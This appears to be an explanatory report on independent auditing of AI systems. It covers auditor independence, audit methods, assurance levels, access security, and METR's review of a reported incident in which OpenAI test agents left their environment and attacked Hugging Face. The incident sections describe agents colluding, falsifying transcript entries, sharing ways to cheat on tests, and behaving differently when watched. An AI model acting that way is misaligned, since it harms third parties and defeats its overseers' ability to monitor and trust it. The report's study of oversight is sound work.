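All this assumes that the company has several auditors to choose from. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that most auditing capacity is in well-resourced places. Developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that offends a developer may therefore lose both a client and its ability to do evaluations.

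Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. They call for training and professional ethics like those in healthcare, law and banking, drawing partly on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Office was still asking experts in June what qualifications and independence it should require of outside evaluators. The companies that signed the White House accord have to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before California's criteria are due.

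The shortage makes independence harder to achieve. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a frontier developer would leave auditors who have few ties to developers but, in many cases, don't know where to look for problems. In a survey for the Virginia study, participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. AB 1405's 12-month wait is a reasonable compromise, because it covers only people who had material responsibility for what they would now audit.

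Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving auditors for particular kinds of work. A firm that can assess an AI tutor for classrooms may know nothing about corporate hacking. Where no firm has all the necessary skills, several could work together, with one accountable for the result. This would suit the clinic company. Ordinary penetration testers, who are plentiful, can examine the gateway and most of the connectors. The company needs a rarer specialist only to test how the model treats hostile letters, and the lead firm could bring one in. If the only specialist available owns shares in the model's supplier, AEF-1's rule would probably not apply, because the supplier is not the company under audit. The tie could still affect the specialist's judgement of the model, so the lead firm should disclose it in the report and have someone without such a tie repeat the most important tests.

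## Access and method: carrying out the audit

The clinic company's auditor has to find out whether anyone other than clinic staff and the support contractor can get through the gateway, and whether the log records every request that passes through it. Before starting, the auditor should write down the questions, the measurements and what would count as a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend this so that nobody can pick a flattering test after seeing the results.

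### The audit step by step

The auditor first reads the design documents. A good diagram of the gateway shows every way in, including password resets, the contractor's support login and any address that engineers use for testing. The auditor marks each point where a mistake would let an unauthorized person in, and spends most of the audit on those points. The documents help the auditor decide what to check, but they are weak evidence of how the system works because they describe only what the engineers intended.

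Interviews show how people actually work. The auditor might ask a support worker to demonstrate a password reset, which is more useful than asking a manager whether staff follow the procedure. If the worker resets the password without checking who is calling, the written procedure offers little protection. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This is a useful exaggeration, but staff can be mistaken or coached, so the auditor also needs records.

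Suppose the company changed 2,000 user accounts in six months, and a clinic manager had to approve each change. The auditor picks 60 changes at random and finds an approval for all of them. If 5% of the changes had lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would include none of them only about 5% of the time. This test works only if the auditor draws the sample from the gateway's own list of changes, because the file of approvals leaves out any change that was never approved.

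The auditor then inspects the code to see how the gateway checks a login, and the configuration to see whether anyone has switched the check off. The auditor also has to confirm that clinics run the same version, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. The auditor has to compare the settings too, because a company may have changed a filter or a standing instruction since the test. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift".

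The auditor then attacks the system under a written agreement that names the targets, the dates, the forbidden methods and the person to phone if something breaks. The auditor tries expired logins, logins from other clinics and the contractor's account, using data for invented patients. These attacks also test the log. If 40 of the auditor's requests get through the gateway but only 39 appear in the log, the missing entry is a finding.

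A control that works during the test week may have failed earlier, so the auditor also needs evidence from the whole audit period. Suppose the logging service stopped for nine of the last 180 days. An auditor who checks 25 days at random has about a 25% chance of missing the failure. A script that checks all 180 days for gaps would find it, provided the missing requests leave a gap, as they will if the gateway numbers each request.

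Finally, the auditor shows the company a draft so that it can correct errors of fact, such as an account listed as live that had closed in May. The company should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want companies to comment only at set points, with a record of each objection and the auditor's response, and arbitration if the two sides cannot agree. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. For example, if the contractor will not hand over its login records, the auditor should count that against the claim.

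### What each kind of access can support

A frontier developer has more to show an auditor, and more to keep secret, than the clinic company does. Black-box access is the access that customers get. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access includes the weights. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like training data, source code, logs and company documents.

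| Access | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A claim that a certain attack works, or failed on certain dates | A claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Interface with safeguards removed | An estimate of what the model could do if its safeguards failed | A claim that the safeguards work in the product on sale |
| Written reasoning and output probabilities | Evidence that the model recognised a test or held back | A claim that the written reasoning is complete |
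| Weights | A deeper search for hidden abilities, including by retraining the model | A claim about who else has a copy |
| Logs | An account of what happened over a whole period | Any claim about events that nobody recorded |
| Code and configuration | A claim that a check exists and is switched on | A claim that staff never bypass it |
| Staff and documents | An account of who makes decisions and who can overrule them | A technical claim that nobody has tested |

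An auditor needs little access to prove that a flaw exists. For example, getting a chatbot to write working attack software through an ordinary account proves that it can. Showing that a model cannot do something requires much more access. If a model refuses a request through the public interface, it may lack the skill, or its safeguards may have stopped it, in which case a better jailbreak could later expose the skill. Auditors therefore ask for "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse.

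Testers who use the public interface can't be sure which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers swap in a weaker model without notice when demand is high, or update the model during an evaluation. Low request limits make it hard to run enough tests. Testers also tend to choose inputs that reflect their assumptions, and because they know little about the model's design, they may misjudge why it gave an answer.

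Internal models have no public interface, and outside testers have often examined only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the recent Hugging Face incident, a hack by an OpenAI agent, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from the change it recommends, since it tests AI systems for deception and is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, meaning one who works inside the developer. Its argument is still sound, because outside testers can't find a problem in a model they don't know exists.

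Brundage and colleagues point out that some tests need an ordinary account rather than privileged access. For example, a criminal might split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. To learn whether the developer would notice, the auditor has to do the same from ordinary accounts, ideally with a promise that the developer won't ban or sue them for it.

Evaluators have gained deeper access since September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was getting "employee-like access". The six-person team has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).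 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had pledged. These arrangements are voluntary, though Illinois's audit law includes rights of access.

Working inside a company gives auditors the contact with staff that Chiodo wants, but he and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards worry that it could weaken the auditors' independence. Edwards calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo describes auditors who go to Friday staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise their new friends. Rotating the auditors would help, but the developer would have to keep teaching new ones how its systems work.

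### The AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much confidence they deserve. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the proposal for these levels, used to lead policy work at OpenAI. He co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that launched in January 2026, when the proposal came out. AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large audit firm. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work.

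| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, including its reasoning and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; habits that differ from the documents; other systems; any deliberate concealment |
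| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems; samples of training logs and data; computing and incident records; staff from several departments | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights and training data of all models; detailed computing records; internal messages about safety; any process or relevant person | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
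| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, with tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware and visits at short notice | Tricks that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does some red teaming and reads what the company provides, but mostly takes the company's word. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion goes out of date quickly and covers little else about the company.

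An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly. The auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, tests the model with its safeguards removed, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or show that a company published only its best results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is lying.

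At AAL-3 the auditor may examine anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. Several accredited auditors take part, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports. The conclusion should very likely be true, but this depends on whether the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Separate teams check each other's work, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

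They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that in the past year built a system within three months of the state of the art. They don't yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone, but they want the leading companies to start trials.

The scale isn't meant for companies like the one that makes the clinic assistant, and even its cheapest level could cost more than a small company spends on security. Such a company can still adopt the scale's best feature, a plain statement of what the audit could have missed.

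### Comparability, feasibility and payment

Two audits at the same level may not deserve the same confidence. Each level combines access, duration, methods and rules about who does the work, and a real audit may score well on one and badly on another. An auditor with full access to the weights for three weeks would get only AAL-1 on a strict reading, because AAL-2 takes months, but could learn things about the model that many AAL-2 auditors would miss. METR's team at Anthropic is also hard to classify. Its access resembles AAL-3 in some ways, but Anthropic can require redactions, and AAL-3 also requires an oversight body that reads the full report.

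Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are preliminary, and they suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone does that, readers should treat "AAL-2" as a summary and ask for the access, dates and methods behind it. They should also check which scale is meant, because "AAL" already stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a rating of how securely people log in. "AAL2" on a security page may therefore have nothing to do with an AI audit.

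AAL-4 isn't technically possible today. In January, Brundage and colleagues called it infeasible and thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They gave early 2027 as a similarly uncertain date for AAL-3. The hardest problem for an auditor is knowing that the company hasn't left anything out. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an evaluator with a desk and a laptop at the company might never hear of a training run in an undisclosed building.

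One proposed remedy is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power so that a large secret training run would show up as a gap in the records. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical at scale. Either method would have more trouble detecting smaller concealments, such as briefly switching off a filter.

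Companies and philanthropists pay for most assessments today. AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the company under audit, but nobody has set up a source of several million dollars a year for each developer. Brundage and colleagues think insurers are promising funders because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. That makes sense for ordinary losses, but an insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has no reason to pay for an audit of that risk. Some of the proposal's supporters also have a financial interest in it. Two of Brundage's co-authors on the proposal work for the AI Underwriting Company, which he lists among AVERI's funders in *The Launch of AVERI*. AVERI says no single donor provides most of its money.

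### Auditors as a route for leaks

Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict access, because an outsider who can inspect a model may also leak it. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the model's weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Outsiders' credentials can also be misused. Forum members used a contractor's credentials to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and a thief could use an auditor's credentials in the same way.

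Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded paper for RUSI, a UK defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, and call the ratings indicative.

Every kind of access carries some risk. Someone with only the public interface can look for jailbreaks or train an imitation of the model on its answers. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Reading evaluation results carries less risk overall, but an attacker may learn from them which defences failed.

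| Risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the model | A sealed environment that blocks exports; records of each session; a duty to destroy data afterwards |
| A rival learns how to rebuild it | Access only to what the task needs; a ban on collecting answers to train an imitation |
| Someone misuses a jailbreak that the auditor found | A limited period for testing; agreed rules on disclosure |
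| Staff expose secrets by accident | Software that detects leaks; security training; a duty to report incidents |
| A thief steals the auditor's login | Hardware security keys; a check of the auditor's own security before access begins |
| Access continues after the audit | Logins that expire automatically; a checklist for closing accounts |

Most of these are ordinary security measures, which makes them easier to adopt. Hurel and colleagues name tampering with the model as a separate risk and rate the access that permits it as the most dangerous, but their table of remedies oddly has no entry for it. Their closest recommendation is to confine any retraining of the model to a sandbox, an isolated copy. An auditor who needs to retrain a model should get a copy that the developer deletes afterwards.

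Security measures can also weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, so the developer could learn from session records exactly what the auditor tests and train the next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. They also suggest that auditors put distinctive "canary" text in the tests and check later whether a model has learned it. As a compromise, a third organisation could hold the session records and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

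Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip where a program can run without revealing its data to the machine's owner, could protect both the developer and the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used them to test a model while hiding the model from the tester and the tests from the developer, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, most auditors who need deep access will have to work on the developer's premises or on its laptops. The clinic company's problem is much easier because it can give its auditor invented patient records and an account that expires on the last day of the audit.

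### AI tools and the pace of methods

Auditors already use AI in their work. CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws in that same product, and METR has used an OpenAI model for some analysis. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to rely heavily on automation because the field is growing too fast for people to do the work alone. Software can monitor a model's public interface for changes in its typical answers, a sign that an earlier audit result may no longer apply. AVERI's BenchRisk tool assesses the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could run it on a developer's private tests and publish a judgement of their quality without revealing the tests.

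AI could also summarise documents that are too sensitive for the auditor to read in full. This would save time and protect secrets, but summaries can omit important details, so the auditor would need to compare some of them with the originals. The auditor should also avoid depending on a model from the company under audit, because it may share the weaknesses of the system it is checking and the company controls when it changes.

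Methods for testing the models themselves are falling behind. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe is asking. The effects were small on average, but models that thought they were talking to employees of an AI lab tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer. An auditor who gets a cautious answer therefore can't be sure that a customer would get the same one. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person asking, but according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, this is no longer visible in newer models. He told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

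Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when nothing in its input indicates that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't let auditors anticipate problems. He is right that a sample of last month's conversations provides little evidence about an unreleased model, but for a model already in use, it would at least show whether the test results were typical. A developer that wants both test results and samples from real use has to let auditors see usage records, which brings back the problems of privacy and leaks.

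The shortage of evaluators makes it harder to catch up. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which most evaluators would be unable to provide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building each evaluation around the developer's safety claims and trying to prove or disprove them. This makes better use of a small team, but it works only if the developer makes claims specific enough to test.

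Ordinary security auditing is more reliable. Penetration testers and SOC 2 auditors have mature methods, and a check for expired logins works much as it did before language models existed. The clinic company can therefore expect a dependable audit of its gateway, but a less certain answer when it later hires a specialist to test how the model handles hostile letters.

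## When the developer sets the terms: METR's work in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over several days, and OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, who joined under a contract with METR. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many outside reviewers of AI companies disclose little about their agreements with those companies, but METR described this one in detail, so readers can see how its terms shaped the result.

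### The dates and the questions

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal services on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. METR's records and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but METR's scope did not include checking the start date. Nearly all the records METR saw dated from 7 July or later, which is why press accounts often describe the period as a single week.

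The agreement, reached on 29 July, limited METR to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and a "yes" would suit it because outsiders had designed the test. But METR had good grounds for giving roughly that answer. The designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to beat in the permitted way, which gave agents assigned those targets a reason to cheat.

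The agreement left out:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the breach went;
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right repairs;
- earlier incidents in training, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

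METR had wanted a broader investigation than OpenAI's terms allowed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR blog post from 28 July, the day before the agreement, which called for investigators to ask which "motives" drove an incident and how training and deployment had produced them. The terms allowed the first question but excluded the second.

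### Six days on site

The team originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

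METR first received about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, then about 200 more. In a draft on 1 August, the team wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was. Two days later they proposed a much broader set of records, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

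On its second visit, METR measured the gap using a separate file of messages that the agents had sent each other. It drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but its transcripts included the sender of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and put the share included at roughly 30%. OpenAI then gave METR about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search that METR could understand.

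In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 99 to an agent in the larger dataset, six of them with less certainty. Given the one untraced message, the share of messages from missing agents could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. METR's conclusion that agents in the dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages is therefore about as strong as the sample allows. Many transcripts have gaps, so METR estimates that it saw a bit over 90% of the activity.

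Other reviewers should copy this check. If METR had accepted the first transcripts without it, METR would have described the attack from a minority of the evidence and might not have known. The check is limited because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign of removals. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

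### Relying on an OpenAI model

METR took no payment for the review. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes this as its standing policy for risk assessments, though METR accepts free access and tokens from developers. For this review, METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

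The team needed that capacity because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check.

METR gives three reasons to doubt this analysis. First, GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of one draft figure and, in another case, inventing differences between two datasets. Second, it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Third, it may have lied. The same model had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew to be unwanted, and METR was not confident that it would catch a lie.

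METR argues that it could not have done the work in the time allowed without AI. That is surely right, but OpenAI set the time limit. With several months, the team could have read far more of the important passages themselves. They could also have compared the results with those of another company's model, if OpenAI had been willing to send its agents' private reasoning to a competitor's product.

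The weakness had at least one visible effect. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcript entries, which METR found only through follow-up work.

### Redactions

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the review, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The two then negotiated wording to mark what was missing, and METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is useful because METR has read the missing text, but readers still have to trust its judgement of what is important.

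Some of the removals were substantial. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property.

OpenAI commented on more than its confidential information. In response, METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. These changes may all have been improvements. Brundage and colleagues propose recording each objection and the auditor's reply, which would let readers judge whether they were.

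### OpenAI's report on itself

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. It covers more than METR's, from the first signs of trouble in May to the break-in to OpenAI's systems in July. According to the report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

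That decision fell within METR's dates but outside its seven questions. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the evaluation continued.

OpenAI writes that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings". Later in the report, it describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's lawyers. That isn't improper, and CrowdStrike may have done excellent work, but a firm that helps a company's lawyers is working for the company, so its work may count as first-party in ISO's terms. Before relying on the validation, a reader would want CrowdStrike's own statement of which findings it checked and how.

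Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also found that OpenAI's 37-page report did not include the instructions OpenAI had given the agents or any code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code in its own account of the attack. METR and Redwood's report was 91 pages long.

The two reports published simultaneously in August corroborate each other only to a limited extent, because METR's evidence came from OpenAI and OpenAI drew on METR's work in its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was out of scope. Hugging Face's account is a better check where the subjects overlap, because Hugging Face had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI.

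### How independent was the review?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the situation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators get only days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

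The wreckage comparison is somewhat unfair. OpenAI says it put the main model in restricted storage, where a later investigator could still examine it, and it gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The complaint about time is much stronger, because even the lowest AI Assurance Level assumes a few weeks to a few months of work.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, thinks METR's need to stay on good terms with OpenAI is a deeper problem. He told Nolan that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Krueger wants dozens of investigators who have no relationship with the developer to protect and can work for as long as they need. Developers may object that this would expose their secrets. According to AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, replies that reviewers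 already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

METR largely admits the problem Krueger describes. In a footnote, it explains that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its conclusions.

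METR accepted the terms for practical reasons. It thinks that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, that OpenAI answered questions openly and shared more data on request, and that the exercise sets a good precedent. The alternative was probably no outside review. Platformer points out that OpenAI gave the researchers access voluntarily and did not have to publish so much detail.

The tests of independence used for choosing an auditor give a mixed result.

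| Tie | Terms of the review | Test met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | No payment, but $400,000 worth of free model use | Mostly |
| Other services | METR had assessed OpenAI's models before, also without payment | Mostly |
| Ownership and employment | Refusing payment does not rule out shares or past jobs | Unclear |
| Control of methods | METR chose its analysis; OpenAI chose the dates and supplied all the internal data | Partly |
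| Control of publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | No |

METR did well on financial independence, which people usually ask about first. The larger threats to its independence were its need for future access and OpenAI's control over publication. The work is probably best described as a partly independent review, and METR was candid about the ways in which it was not independent. It was not an audit, because METR had no standard against which OpenAI could pass or fail.

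### What the report can and cannot support

METR's report is good evidence of the attack's broad course and of hundreds of agents cooperating in it. The final dataset covers most of the activity. METR also quotes agents who recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and a single genuine quotation is enough to show that this happened.

Counts are weaker evidence. For example, an analysis model examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and labelled 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored. The team did not have time to inspect those labels in detail. Findings that something did not happen are weaker still. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, but this finding depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having searched the transcripts competently and honestly.

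The report cannot support a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem, that its safeguards are now adequate, or that the attack was an isolated case. Within two weeks of publication, Reuters reported another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to share ways of cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that story. According to Nolan, unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. METR could not have warned its readers about a wider pattern, because the terms of its review excluded the question.

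### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR had worked with OpenAI on different terms earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, studied the danger from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

| Term | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face review |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A planned pilot with four developers | An incident at one developer |
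| Models | Each developer's most capable internal models at the time | No access to the main model |
| Information | How capable the models were, how each company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers |
| Control of publication | Each company approved the non-public evidence about itself | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

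In the May exercise, METR could also examine how the companies monitored their agents. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to set up a hidden group of AI agents. Wiblin adds that no existing regulation set out to measure this danger. In the August review, METR could not assess OpenAI's monitoring, even though that monitoring had just failed.

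Having four participants may also have helped, since a company that refused would have stood out. But the companies had similar control over publication. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence was made public, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's own summary.

The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) is that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. This is some evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions even when developers set the terms, although readers can't see whether the companies held back stronger evidence.

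### The October dismissals

Both reviews depended on help from the developers' staff. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, in a published letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three denied mishandling sensitive information.

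Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, and was given no further details. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

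OpenAI disputes this. It said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trustworthy recipient. Korbak's account also doesn't establish that the communication was about the Hugging Face review.

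The dismissals could seriously affect future reviews under either account. The researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues less willing to speak openly about safety. A reviewer who can't search a company's systems has to rely on staff to explain what data exists and what is missing, and employees who don't know which answers could get them fired are safest volunteering nothing.

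A developer can reduce that fear by stating in the access agreement what staff may share with the reviewer and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. The clinic company needs the same clause for its support workers.

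## Reading and writing the audit report

Clinics won't see the auditor at work, so they have to judge the clinic assistant by the auditor's report. Illinois's audit law will specify what a report on a large frontier developer must contain, but for a voluntary security review the auditor and client usually decide what the report contains. A useful report has the seven parts below. The examples are invented.

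| Part | What it tells the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The standard or claim the auditor tested | "Only clinic staff and the support contractor can pass the gateway, and the log records every request that passes" |
| Scope | Components, versions, period and exclusions | Gateway 3.1 and logging service 2.0, January to June 2026; not the model, document store or connectors |
| Method | Who tested, for how long and with what access | Two testers, 15 days, with the source code and 60 of 2,000 account changes |
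| Findings | What went wrong, why, and how much it matters | The log stopped for nine days in March because a disk was full; high severity |
| Management's reply | Whether the company agrees, and what it will do | "We agree, and have added an alarm" |
| Remediation | Whether anyone checked the repair | On 14 August the auditor filled the disk on a test copy, and the alarm went off |
| Conclusion | How far the system met the criteria | The gateway met the claim; the log did not meet it on nine days |

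The alarm in this example will shorten the next gap in the log but won't prevent one, so the auditor should record the finding as only partly resolved. A clinic can see that the problem is only partly fixed because the report gives both the cause and the repair. If the finding read "logging weakness, resolved", nobody outside the company could tell that the disk might fill again.

### Levels of assurance and types of opinion

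Accountants have standard terms for how strong a conclusion is. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence for a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked "in all material respects". A problem is material if it is big enough to affect a reader's decision. To give limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. An auditor who looked at very little could truthfully write this, even though it can sound like confirmation that nothing is wrong.

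Brundage and colleagues also call their lowest AI Assurance Level "limited assurance", so readers who see the phrase should check which scale the auditor used.

| Opinion | Meaning | What could lead to it at the clinic company |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The claim holds in all material respects | The log is complete |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a stated problem | The log is complete except for nine days in March |
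| Adverse | The problems are so widespread that the claim is wrong | The log misses a tenth of all requests throughout the period |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to form an opinion | The company has deleted most of the log |

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor gives no opinion. The client specifies the steps and the auditor reports what happened, for example that 58 of 60 account changes had an approval. The reader has to decide whether 58 is good enough and whether those were the right steps. This works well for a clinic with one narrow question and someone who can interpret the answer.

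### SOC 2 reports
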